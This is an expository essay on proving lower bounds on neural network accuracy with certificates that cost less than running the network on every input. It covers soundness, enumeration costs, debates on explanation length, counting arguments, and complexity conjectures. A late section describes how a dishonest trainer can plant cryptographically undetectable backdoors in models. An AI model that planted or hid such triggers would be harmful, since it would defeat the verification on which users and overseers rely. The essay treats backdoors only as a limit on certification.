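# When a proof as large as a neural network is cheaper than running the network on every input

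## Neural networks, certificates and the cost of trying every input

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates by doing arithmetic with a long list of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs on example data are mostly right. No programmer writes the result, and the weights do not directly show how the network will behave on a new input. Developers therefore mostly run the network on a sample of inputs and count the mistakes. A sample gives a good estimate of average performance, but it can miss a small group of inputs on which the network fails badly.

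Running the network on every possible input leaves no such gap, and neither does proving, from the weights, a statement that covers all the inputs together. The proof can take far less computation, even when it is as long as the list of weights, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length and the number of weights does not.

### What a network computes

The main examples here are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In a language model the tokens are words and pieces of words, and in a toy network they may be whole numbers. The context length is the largest number of tokens the network can take at once.

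A forward pass is one run of the network on one input. The computer looks up a list of numbers for each token, multiplies these lists by tables of weights, combines information from different positions, and computes a score for every item in the vocabulary. The item with the highest score is the network's answer.

Nearly all the work in a forward pass is multiplication by weights, and each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass therefore takes about two operations per weight per token, a rule of thumb given in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the same factor of two but notes exceptions, such as networks that use one weight in many places. Some large models also use only a fraction of their weights for each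 token. Qwen 3 Coder Next, one of the models in *You don't need long context* (2026), uses 3 billion of its 80 billion.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.) Each network has 8,320 weights, so by the rule of thumb a forward pass on four tokens takes about 67,000 operations.

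### The form of the theorem

A proof needs an exact statement to prove, and "the network works well" is not one. Gross and colleagues use a single template. Write M for the network, t for an input and l for the correct answer to it, so that M(t) is the answer the network gives. Let f be a scoring function, for instance 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let D be a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and correct answers. The theorem then has the form

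E₍l,t₎∼D [ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

In words, the expected score of M on inputs from D is at least b. If the score is 1 or 0 and every input is equally likely, the left-hand side is the network's accuracy, the fraction of inputs it gets right.

The number b is the bound. If the true accuracy is 99.9%, a proof with b = 95% is fairly tight. A proof with b = 0 is vacuous, since accuracy can't be lower than 0. The template works for any exactly defined score and any D, but the choice of D is part of the claim, so a bound for uniformly random sequences need not hold for the sequences people type.

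The template above concerns one finished network, with its weights fixed, over its whole range of inputs. Most formal verification of neural networks has instead dealt with local robustness, meaning whether a small change to one given input can change the answer. Much of learning theory proves results about training procedures, which then apply to whatever network the procedure produces.

### Soundness, and a proof in two parts

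A certificate is data that a checking procedure uses to confirm a stated fact about a network. The certificate can come from any source and be produced by any method, because the checker verifies all of it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) therefore allows the program that searches for a certificate to be untrusted, provided that the certificate is explicit and a machine can check it.

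The guarantee then depends entirely on the checker being sound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) defines soundness for accuracy. Its checker V takes the weights θ and a text π that supposedly describes how the network works, and returns a number. V is sound if V(θ, π) is never greater than the true accuracy, whatever π contains. A checker that copied a number out of π would be unsound, because somebody could write "100%" there for a network that is always wrong. With a sound checker, a mistaken description may produce a low number, but that number is still a true lower bound on the accuracy.

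Gross and colleagues get soundness by building each proof from two parts. They start from a computation C, a program that takes the weights of a network and returns a number. The first part of the proof, Q, is a general mathematical argument that C never overstates the performance of any network of the given design. For every such network M′,

C(M′) ≤ E₍l,t₎∼D [ f(l, M′(t)) ]

The second part is the trace of running C on the particular network M, which records every arithmetic step and ends in C(M) = b. Since C never returns more than a network's expected score, and it returns b for M, the expected score of M is at least b. *LLM2Cert* (2026) makes the same division in another verification setting, pairing general theorems about what a valid certificate implies with a separate check that each proposed certificate is valid.

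The trace is much longer than Q. Q is ordinary mathematics that mentions no particular weights and covers all networks of one design, so it would be no longer for eight billion weights than for eight thousand. The trace has to process the actual weights, and just reading them in takes more steps than any reasonable Q contains. Gross and colleagues therefore estimate the length of the whole proof by the length of the trace. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on the same work, makes the same approximation. Q is also reusable. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on the four-number task, and a given Q served for all of them, with a new run of C for each.

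"Proof length" here means the amount of computation needed to check the proof, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues note that one can mechanically turn the trace of a sound program into a formal proof whose length is proportional to the program's running time. Equating length with computation assumes a proof system in which checking time is proportional to length. In some systems, a short proof can require a long calculation to check, and in those cases Gross and colleagues would count the steps of the check.

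Q is about exact real numbers, but computers round, so the proofs discussed here strictly apply only to an idealised network without rounding. Gross and colleagues say that a complete proof would also need to bound the rounding error in C and in the network, and they leave both bounds to future work. This matters because a network's behaviour can depend on how a machine does its arithmetic. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order and precision of that arithmetic and behave differently as a result, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

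### What enumeration costs

Brute-force enumeration, running the network on every input and recording the results, is itself a proof of this two-part kind. C runs the forward pass on each possible input, compares the answer with the correct one, and returns the fraction that match. The Topos Institute slides write it as five lines of code. Q is trivial, because C(M) equals the accuracy by definition and so cannot exceed it. All of the length is in the trace:

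cost of enumeration = number of inputs × cost of one forward pass

A model with a vocabulary of v tokens and n positions has v^n possible inputs. For 64 tokens and 4 positions, that is 64^4 = 16,777,216. At 67,000 operations per input, running the model on all of them takes about 10^12 operations. Gross and colleagues, who estimate operations by tracking them through their own code, report a higher figure of about 2^47, or 1.4 × 10^14. Either amount is manageable. Jason Gross said in episode 40 of the AI safety podcast AXRP that the full run takes a minute or a minute and a half (Filan, 2025).

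Extending the same design to 20 positions adds 512 weights, to represent the 16 new positions, and makes the network about 6% larger. The number of inputs grows by a factor of nearly 10^29, to 64^20, or about 1.3 × 10^36. Gross and colleagues estimate that enumeration would take about 2^148 operations, roughly 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The two-operations rule gives a smaller total, but still more than 10^18 times that of the training run. Enumeration is therefore infeasible even for a task as simple as finding the largest of 20 small numbers.

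A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 has 50,000^1,000 possible inputs, or about 10^4,699. These sizes are close to those of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which had a vocabulary of about 50,000, a context of 1,024 and, in its largest version, 1.5 billion weights, according to the notes in *GPT-2 Decoder Language Model*. With that many weights, one forward pass over 1,000 tokens takes about 3 × 10^12 operations, so running the model on every input would take roughly 10^4,711 operations.

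The forward pass contributes only 12 to that exponent, so faster hardware and smaller networks make little difference. A network that needed a millionth of the compute would lower the exponent by 6, to 4,705, while one extra token of context would multiply the total compute by 50,000.

This example is small by current standards. The gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025 have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026), and the large open-weight models in *You don't need long context* have context windows of 200,000 to 1 million tokens. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a context window of 1 million, the number of possible inputs has about 5.3 million digits.

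Limiting the guarantee to sensible text would still leave too many inputs to try. It would exclude almost all of these sequences, which are gibberish and arguably need no guarantee. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, a context of 1,000 tokens would allow 10^1,000 sequences.

### The two extremes

Where enumeration is possible, its bound equals the true accuracy, so no other proof can give a better one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a later paper on extending such proofs to language models, describes enumeration as giving a perfect bound but requiring the maximum computation to evaluate.

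The empty proof is at the opposite extreme. Accuracy is a fraction of the inputs, so it lies between 0% and 100% for any network, and showing this requires no computation or knowledge of the weights. Wu and colleagues include the empty proof in their framework as a sound but useless checker that returns 0 for every network.

One can move between the two extremes without any insight into the network by running it on only some of the inputs and counting the rest as mistakes. If the network is run on half of the inputs and gets them all right, its accuracy is at least 50%. Gross explained to Filan that the network need not be perfect, because the proof can include only the inputs it gets right. The bound then rises linearly with the amount of computation until it reaches the network's true accuracy.

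This straight line is the baseline for any cleverer proof, but enumeration is hopeless for long inputs. With 20 positions, running the network on 10^18 sequences, already an enormous job, would certify an accuracy of less than one part in 10^18. To do better, C has to settle vast numbers of inputs with a single calculation, using only the weights. How much less computation than enumeration can this take, and how close to the true accuracy can its bound remain?

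## What a proof shortens: the computation over all inputs, not the weights

Researchers who try to explain neural networks usually want short explanations. "Short" can mean a brief description of the weights or of the function the network computes, or it can mean a quick check that these particular weights behave as claimed. Only a quick check can replace running the network on every input, and a brief description may do little to provide one.

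### Describing a network and checking it

In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Filan suggests grading an explanation by the size of the compressed file that would hold it. Gross, who led the work on the four-number networks, replies with the extreme case of a network that computes the maximum perfectly. "It computes max" fully describes that network's behavior in three words, but anyone could write the same words about a network that gets every answer wrong. Checking whether the description is true of a given network would still require running it on all 16.8 million inputs or finding some other proof.

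A brief description of the weights can also be complete without giving a bound on accuracy. Gross and colleagues trained their 151 networks with one procedure and changed only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The training code and the seed 123 are in principle enough to regenerate all 8,320 weights of the network they examined most closely, but no bound on its accuracy follows from them.

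Simplicity is usually measured by how something is described. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list among these measures the length of an explanation in bits and the length of the shortest program that generates it. For proofs about networks, they instead use the amount of computation required, and they consider it an open question which measure is right for interpretability. They also describe two research teams that analysed the same model on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms. A shorter description of the task could not have shown which team, if either, was right.

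Turning the description "it computes max" into a proof requires connecting it to the weights. Gross divides this work into two parts. The first explains how a network of some idealised design could get the right answer, and the second shows that the actual weights are close enough to the ideal. In the proofs by Wu and colleagues about group operations (a family of algebraic tasks that includes addition on a clock face), the first part takes very little computation. The idealised network has only a few settings, and from these the checker computes a margin, meaning how far the real network can differ from the ideal before its answer changes. Bounding the distance between the ideal and the real weights takes about as much computation as several forward passes. Gross told Filan that this accounts for essentially all of the proof.

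The second part is long because it has to rule out possible failures. Gross compares it to explaining how a person grows. A tiny dose of some poisons would stop growth, so a complete explanation must describe the growth processes and also show that no molecule in the body acts like such a poison. Likewise, a proof about the maximum network must show that its thousands of small, seemingly unimportant numbers never add up to a wrong answer.

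### P × N and P + N

Running a network with P weights on all N inputs takes about P × N operations, ignoring small factors for additions and the number of tokens. A proof has to take fewer operations than this. Gross's ideal is about P + N, which means going through the weights once and the inputs once. He reports that a proof about one part of a modular-addition network comes close to this ideal.

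For a network with P = 1 million weights and a list of N = 1 billion inputs, enumeration needs 10^15 operations, or about eleven and a half days on a computer that does a billion operations per second. The same computer would do P + N operations, which is 1.001 billion, in about one second.

Now suppose the explanation is clumsy, and the checker has to do a thousand operations per weight before processing the inputs. The weights and the inputs then take a billion operations each, or two seconds in all. This explanation would be absurdly long as a description of the network, a thousand times longer than a copy of the weights, but checking it as a proof is still 500,000 times faster than running the network on every input. In this example, the work could grow to nearly a billion operations per weight before the saving disappeared.

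The checker's work can grow with the number of weights plus the number of inputs, rather than with their product, only if it processes the weights once and reuses the results for many inputs. Gross thinks proofs can be shortened only because networks do not treat every input as a special case.

The N in P + N assumes that the inputs come as a list, such as a collection of texts, that somebody has to read. For the network that finds the largest of 20 numbers, N is about 10^36, so even P + N operations are too many to carry out. But a simple rule generates those inputs, so nobody has to read them. Once the code in the Topos Institute slides has settled a group of sequences, it computes the group's size with a counting formula and adds that number to the total. When a rule defines the inputs, a proof can take far fewer than N operations, and the weights may again account for much of its length.

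### Bushnaq and Gross on the right length

Some interpretability researchers hope to make a network safe by describing every part of it, and they speak of a trade-off between the precision of such a description and its length. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that this concern seemed premature. Bushnaq does not understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar lacks the principle of the combustion engine, and a drawing of every plate and cable would not help, however long or short it was. The equivalent of that principle for a language model would be a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write by hand, without any training procedure.

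Gross replied that Bushnaq had picked the wrong "length". The blueprint corresponds to the list of weights, but the long end of the trade-off is the record of running the network on every piece of its training data. In the terms used above, Gross's trade-off starts from P × N, while the one Bushnaq dismissed starts from P. Gross also argued that the long record can serve as an explanation. A scholar who already knew that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal, and that petrol burns and expands, would eventually be convinced by a frame-by-frame account of the moving car. The only remaining task would be to fit the whole account into one person's head. Gross wrote that for neural networks, people already have the building blocks, which are ordinary arithmetic operations.

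Gross's measure of length is the right one for anyone who wants a guarantee, because the weights are available from the start, while establishing what they do on every input takes a lot of computation.

Bushnaq was asking for something else, though, which a guarantee might not supply. The scholar could check every frame, agree that the car moves, and still be unable to build an engine. Similarly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the record of a single forward pass is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input, but they consider it a poor explanation because it simplifies nothing and treats each input separately.

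Gross hopes that shortening the record will reveal the principle, but the evidence is mixed. He told Filan that whenever he got stuck shortening a proof about modular addition, he found something about the network that he had not understood. But he and his colleagues concede that their proofs about the four-number networks led to no qualitatively new insights. There may also be no principle to find. Another commenter replied to Bushnaq that language models might not have key internal gears, and that a short program sketch might not be illuminating. That would be a problem for Bushnaq's project, but a proof that takes less computation than running the network on every input could still exist, since it requires only that many inputs share the same work.

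Bushnaq and Gross are closer in practice than their exchange suggests. Bushnaq later co-wrote a paper on splitting a network's weights into simpler components, and its subtitle includes "Minimizing Mechanistic Description Length". AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025) discusses the paper. Gross named this method and crosscoders as the interpretability work that comes closest to P + N.

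### Explanations larger than the network

Filan objected that Gross's proofs seemed to compress the network after all, since they replace a table of weights with a simpler one and then bound the error. Gross answered that an explanation can also be larger than what it explains. His example is a dictionary of features, which are patterns that recur in a network's activations (the intermediate numbers of a forward pass). The dictionary often has many more features than a layer has activations, but only a few are active on any one input.

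Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of a million weights to produce another list of 1,000 numbers. A dictionary for this layer has 16,000 features, each a list of 1,000 numbers, so it is 16 times as large as the table. Suppose also that every input to the layer is a weighted sum of 20 features. The checker first multiplies each feature by the table and stores the results, which takes 16 billion multiplications. It can then compute the layer's output for any input as the same weighted sum of the 20 stored results, which takes 20,000 multiplications. Checking that the weighted features add up to the input takes another 20,000. The total is 40,000 multiplications per input, compared with a million for the layer itself.

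Over a billion inputs, the work falls from 10^15 multiplications to about 4 × 10^13, and the 16 billion done at the start add little to that total. The saving depends on how few features are active. With 500 active per input there would be no saving, and with all 16,000 active the dictionary would be far slower than the network.

The example is also easier than real cases. Real dictionaries reproduce activations only approximately, and real networks contain nonlinear steps, where the combined effect of two features differs from the sum of their separate effects. A proof has to bound both errors. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how to do this in principle, but with current dictionaries the errors are too large to prove a non-vacuous bound on a full model.

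Networks that use only a fraction of their weights for each token save work in a similar way. Gross expects even the brute-force proof for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with between 600 and 700 billion weights, to be about as long as one for an ordinary model with 40 billion. A description of the weights still has to include all of them.

### Weights that the checker never reads

Gross described a proof length proportional to the number of weights as potentially the shortest one could aim for, and there is a simple argument for this.

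The computation C must never overstate the accuracy of any network of the given design. Suppose C returns the bound b for a network M without reading one of its weights. If M′ is M with that weight changed to any other number, C takes the same steps on M′ and again returns b, so b must also be a true bound for M′. Therefore, if some value of the weight would ruin the network, b can be no higher than the ruined network's accuracy.

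Skipping just one of the four-number network's 8,320 weights can prevent a checker from certifying high accuracy. The network computes a score for each of its 64 possible answers by summing 32 products of a weight and an activation. If a checker skips one of the 32 weights in the score for the answer 17, it has to allow for any value of that weight. The activation that the weight multiplies is positive on some inputs and negative on others (assuming it is never exactly zero). An enormous positive weight would make the network answer 17 whenever the activation is positive, and an enormous negative weight would do so whenever it is negative. One of these two values would make the network answer 17 on at least half of all inputs, but 17 is the right answer for only about 0.13% of all inputs. The checker therefore cannot certify an accuracy above about 50.1%, although the networks are right 99.92%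 of the time on average.

Adding a certificate does not let the checker avoid reading the weight. The certificate could include the weight's value, but the checker would have to read the actual weight to confirm that the two match. Otherwise, it would accept the same certificate for the ruined network.

The argument has exceptions. Filan remarked that one could do better than looking at everything only by knowing in advance that some part did not matter. A weight that the network always multiplies by zero is one such part. The four-number network has a separate row of 32 weights for each number from 0 to 63, and it uses a row only when that number appears in the input. If the theorem covers only sequences of numbers below 32, this design lets the checker ignore the other 32 rows, or 1,024 weights. Often, though, whether a weight is multiplied by zero depends on other weights. To show that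 a unit inside a network never switches on, the checker has to read the weights that lead into it before it can skip the ones that lead out.

A checker can also skip a weight if something limits its range in advance, such as a number format that only holds values from −0.01 to 0.01. The general argument Q then covers only networks stored in that format. Suppose the skipped weight multiplies an activation no larger than 5. It can then raise or lower a score by at most 0.05, so if the right answer leads by 1 without it, the right answer still wins. But the checker must assume the worst case for every weight it skips, and thirty such weights in the same score could shift it by 1.5, which is more than the lead. Even with a limited range, a checker can therefore skip only a few of the weights.

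## Counting arguments and hardness results: which functions have no short certificate

A strong bound usually requires reading every weight, but that may not be enough. For some networks with only a few thousand weights, each with an obvious purpose, nobody knows how to prove certain facts with much less work than running the network on every input. The difficulty there comes from the computation. A simpler counting argument seems to rule out short certificates for almost every function, but it has little to do with neural networks.

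### Why most functions have no short description

A Boolean function of n bits takes n zeros and ones and returns a single zero or one. It has 2^n possible inputs, so its truth table, the complete list of its outputs, has 2^n entries. Each entry can be 0 or 1 regardless of the others, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions.

Suppose a certificate is a string of at most m bits that must determine the whole function. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^m = 2^(m+1) − 1 strings of at most m bits. Each string determines at most one function, so fewer than 2^(m+1) functions have a certificate.

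For n = 20, the truth table has 1,048,576 entries, so there are 2^1,048,576 functions. Fewer than 2^1,000,001 of them, or under one in 10^14,000, have a certificate of a million bits or less. Fewer than one function in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than its table.

Claude Shannon used this kind of count in 1949 to show that almost every function of n bits needs a circuit of at least about 2^n/n components, or about 52,000 for n = 20. A cruder count for n = 20 starts with the 16 functions that a two-input logic gate can compute. In a circuit with 30,000 gates, each input to a gate comes from one of the 20 input bits or one of the 30,000 gates. That gives 16 × 30,020² choices per gate, or about 2^33.75, and fewer than 2^1,013,000 circuits. There are vastly more functions of 20 bits than that, so almost all of them need more than 30,000 gates.

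A forward pass on a computer is also a circuit, because the computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. So no small network computes a typical function of 20 bits.

### A network is already a short description

The counting argument is about functions picked at random from all possible functions, and nobody obtains a neural network that way. If a network design has 10,000 weights of eight bits each, then the design and 80,000 bits of weights determine every output. The design can therefore compute at most 2^80,000 of the 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 bits. Because the weights themselves serve as a short description, any function computed by such a network is among the rare functions that have one.

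The same is true of the four-number networks. At 32 bits per weight, 8,320 weights take about 266,000 bits, while a full list of 16.8 million answers between 0 and 63 takes about 100 million bits.

The counting argument also applies only if a certificate determines the whole function. A certificate for "accuracy is at least 95%" need not, and the same string could certify many networks. Counting functions therefore cannot show that a particular network lacks a short proof of a bound.

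### Checkers that see only outputs

A checker that ignores the weights is much more limited. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, and the checker runs the network on q of them and gets a right answer each time. Some other function gives the same q answers and is wrong on all the remaining inputs, so its accuracy is q/N. The checker gets the same outputs in both cases, so it must return the same lower bound on accuracy. For a sound checker, that bound is at most q/N.

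To certify an accuracy of b, the checker must therefore observe correct outputs on at least a fraction b of the inputs. For 95% accuracy on the four-number task, that means 15.9 million runs out of a possible 16.8 million. A certificate does not reduce this number, since the checker would accept the same certificate for the bad function. No method that uses only the network's outputs can beat the straight line from the empty proof to full enumeration.

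This argument assumes that the outputs could come from any function, but the size of a network limits which functions it can compute. The design with 80,000 bits of weights allows at most 2^80,000 networks. Suppose its inputs are 100 bits long and we pick 1.1 million of them at random. A given network with accuracy below 95% answers all of them correctly with probability less than 2^−81,000, so the chance that even one such network passes is below 2^−1,000. Almost any list of 1.1 million inputs would therefore expose every network of this design with accuracy below 95%, although there are about 10^30 possible inputs.

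But a proof must also show that the chosen list is good, and the obvious way is to try all 2^80,000 networks. The practical way to reduce this work and still get a guarantee with no chance of error is to read the weights.

### Labels without a pattern

The theorem compares a network's answers with the correct ones, which can also take a lot of computation to account for. A network whose weights are all zero answers 0 to every input, and one pass over the weights establishes this. If the inputs are a list of a million items whose correct labels were each chosen by a coin toss, the network's accuracy is the fraction of labels that are 0, or about 50%.

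A checker has to count any label it skips as a mistake, for the same reason it has to count an unseen output as one. To certify the full 50%, it must read about 500,000 labels, even if the network is simple and a certificate lists where all the zeros are.

A proof about the four-number task doesn't need to read through a list of labels, because a rule determines the right answers. No such rule exists for the labels people attach to photographs, so a proof about them has to read every label at least once.

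The counting argument also applies to a network that correctly reproduces labels chosen by coin toss. There are 2^1,000,000 ways to label a million inputs this way, and a network with far fewer than a million bits of weights can match only a tiny fraction of them. It needs about 125,000 eight-bit weights to fit a typical set perfectly. Such a network has in effect memorised the truth table, and no explanation of what it computes can be much shorter than that table.

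### Building a network from a logical formula

Even with a simple network and a simple rule for the right answers, a proof can be hard to find or very long. The standard examples use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common component of neural networks that returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise.

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "x or y" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). If x and y are both 0, the ReLU returns 1 and the result is 0. If either is 1, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. "Not x" is 1 − x. To test whether m conditions all hold, the network adds their results and computes ReLU(sum − (m − 1)), which is 1 if every condition holds and 0 otherwise.

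For example, the conditions on two variables could be "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". Each of the four possible inputs breaks exactly one of them, so the sum is always 3 and the output is always ReLU(3 − 3) = 0. Without the last condition, the input x = y = 1 satisfies the other three, and the output on that input is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1.

A formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values makes all its conditions hold. Saying that no input makes this network output 1 is therefore the same as saying that the formula is unsatisfiable.

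A formula with 100 variables and 500 conditions, each involving three variables, gives a network with about 2,500 weights and 2^100 inputs, or roughly 10^30, which is too many to try. Anybody can read the formula off the weights and say what each ReLU is for, but they can understand the mechanism completely without knowing whether any input satisfies all 500 conditions at once.

A slightly weaker claim about the same network can be very easy to prove. Suppose 30 of the conditions share no variables. Each fails on one input in eight, independently of the others, so all 30 hold on only (7/8)^30 of the inputs, or 1.8%. If the correct answer is always 0, this short calculation certifies an accuracy of at least 98.2%, and the hard part is ruling out errors on the remaining inputs.

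### NP-completeness and the difficulty of counting

Katz, Barrett and colleagues stated in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Some input makes the network output 1" is a claim of this kind, because the input is the certificate and one forward pass checks it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

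*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. A network accepts fractional inputs such as 0.3, which are neither true nor false, so the construction needs a component that detects them, and the original component missed some. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

The other gap was that nobody had shown the certificate, an input made of real numbers, could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used a different certificate, a list of which ReLUs are on and off. Once that list is fixed, only linear inequalities remain, which standard methods solve quickly. A network with few ReLUs is therefore easy to verify, because k ReLUs allow at most 2^k on-off patterns.

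Otherwise, the problem stays NP-hard even for simple networks. Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with a single hidden layer, and for networks whose weights take only three values.

These results concern the time needed to find an answer, not the length of a proof, which differs sharply between "yes" and "no" answers. If some input produces a 1, a single forward pass on that input proves it. If none does, there is no such input to show. Whether every true claim of the second kind has a short proof depends on whether NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable certificates. Most complexity theorists expect that the two classes differ, but proving it would require a kind of result that nobody knows how to obtain. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes unconditional lower bounds for general computation as far beyond current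 techniques.

Exact accuracy is even harder to establish, because it depends on how many inputs satisfy the formula. If every condition involves only two variables, a fast algorithm can tell whether any input satisfies the formula. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting those inputs takes nearly exponential time unless a conjecture about counting fails. A checker may therefore learn quickly that a network makes mistakes but have no practical way to find out exactly how many.

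### Conjectures about the size of the saving

NP-completeness does not rule out large savings over enumeration. A proof of 2^(n/2) steps would be impractically long for large n, but its length would still be only the square root of the 2^n steps that enumeration takes. Several conjectures limit such savings, but the best-known one turned out to be false in October 2026.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm that decides whether formulas with n variables and three variables per condition are satisfiable needs 2^(cn) steps. The strong version, SETH, is that for every ε > 0 there is some number k such that formulas with k variables per condition need 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Under SETH, the advantage over trying every input shrinks to nothing as conditions get longer.

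Both are about algorithms. *Nondeterministic extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and consequences for non-reducibility* (Carmosino, Gao and colleagues, 2015) proposes a counterpart for proofs, the nondeterministic strong exponential time hypothesis (NSETH). Under NSETH, for every ε > 0 there is some k for which certain unsatisfiable k-CNF formulas in n variables have no proof of unsatisfiability that a computer can check in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. If NSETH is true, some claims about ReLU networks have no proof much shorter than enumeration.

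Carmosino and colleagues found this plausible because researchers had studied many proof systems and none had done significantly better for large k. They were more cautious about checkers that can use randomness, since a known interactive proof lets such a checker confirm even the number of satisfying inputs in about 2^(n/2) steps.

OpenAI and Anthropic then published algorithms, both found by AI, that count the satisfying inputs of any formula with a fixed number of variables per condition. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the number of steps as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), up to a polynomial factor. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes both ETH and SETH. According to Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), there was a simpler refutation by late November.

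If these algorithms exist, NSETH is also false. When one of them counts zero satisfying inputs, the trace of its run proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, and for large n that proof is shorter than NSETH allows.

However, the new algorithms save no time on any formula that a computer can hold. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's method amounts to exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses (conditions). According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm of this type beats the best earlier methods for three-variable clauses until the formula has about 2^6,000 variables. Both thresholds far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is around 2^266.

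A weaker conjecture, the satisfiability hypothesis (SH), is consistent with the new algorithms. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed it in 1990, and it rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L, for any fixed ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues show that SH is equivalent to the same statement about formulas with three variables per condition, with the number of variables, n, in place of L. The new algorithms don't violate this bound because their exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. They are also consistent with a version of SH about proof length.

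Another open conjecture, closer to neural networks, is that no algorithm can solve the problem in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial factor when conditions can have any length. A single ReLU can take any number of inputs, so the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − ... − xₙ) tests a condition on all n variables at once. Networks with one hidden layer can therefore encode the formulas this conjecture covers.

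These results are harder to apply to networks that do ordinary arithmetic. Using a satisfiability algorithm requires turning the forward pass into a formula, and the steps of the calculation become extra variables. Fortnow makes the same point about other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, where the translation adds so many variables that nothing is gained.

*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) extends the saving to any machine that guesses an answer and then checks it. This does not remove the obstacle, because the saving depends on the machine's running time t, not on the number of bits it guesses. For the four-number task, the guess is 24 bits and the check is a forward pass of about 67,000 operations. Even if each operation counted as a single step, the general method would take about 2^(t/√log t)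 ≈ 2^16,700 steps, ignoring constants, compared with 2^24 forward passes for enumeration.

### Backdoors that the weights do not reveal

In the examples built from formulas, the network's mechanism is in plain view, and only its consequences are hard to work out. Cryptography can hide the mechanism as well. A backdoor is a behaviour set off by a secret trigger in the input, and *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a dishonest trainer can conceal one.

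The first works for any model and uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a valid signature and changes the answer if there is one. Without the key, no feasible amount of testing will turn up a trigger. But the weights contain the signature check, so someone who reads them might notice it.

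The second method hides the backdoor from people who have the weights, the design and the training data. It applies to certain networks in which inputs pass through a layer of random numbers and only the part after that layer is trained. The dishonest trainer tampers with the random numbers but otherwise uses the prescribed training procedure and data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible computation can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one.

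This result limits which networks can be certified. Suppose a fast, sound checker could certify, from the weights alone, that honest networks of this type have no triggers. Because the checker is sound, it would never certify a backdoored network, so anyone could use it to tell honest networks from backdoored ones, which the result rules out. The checker must therefore reject nearly all the honest networks too, including any that have no triggers.

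The argument rules out only checkers that start from the weights and do a feasible amount of work, so extra evidence might get around it. For example, an honest trainer could show that the random numbers came from a public source that nobody could influence. In 2025 Goldwasser and a different group of colleagues also published a way to remove some backdoors without detecting them. A proof would then be about the cleaned-up model.

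The cryptographic assumptions are unproved, and a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems would break them. The October 2026 algorithms are far too slow to break them at any realistic size.

### Whether trained networks are worst cases

People who verify networks can reply that nobody trains a network to encode a hard logical formula. Katz and colleagues stated the NP-completeness result in the same paper in which they verified 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, so it has up to 2^300 (about 10^90) on-off patterns. Their program still proved several properties, for instance that the system always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. It could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search, which cut the work by a factor of ten or more.

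The hardness results do not rule out such successes. They imply, given the conjectures, that no checker can be sound, fast and precise on every network. A useful checker must be sound on every network, but it can return a bound of 0 for the difficult ones, and it needs to be fast and precise only on the networks that people want to certify.

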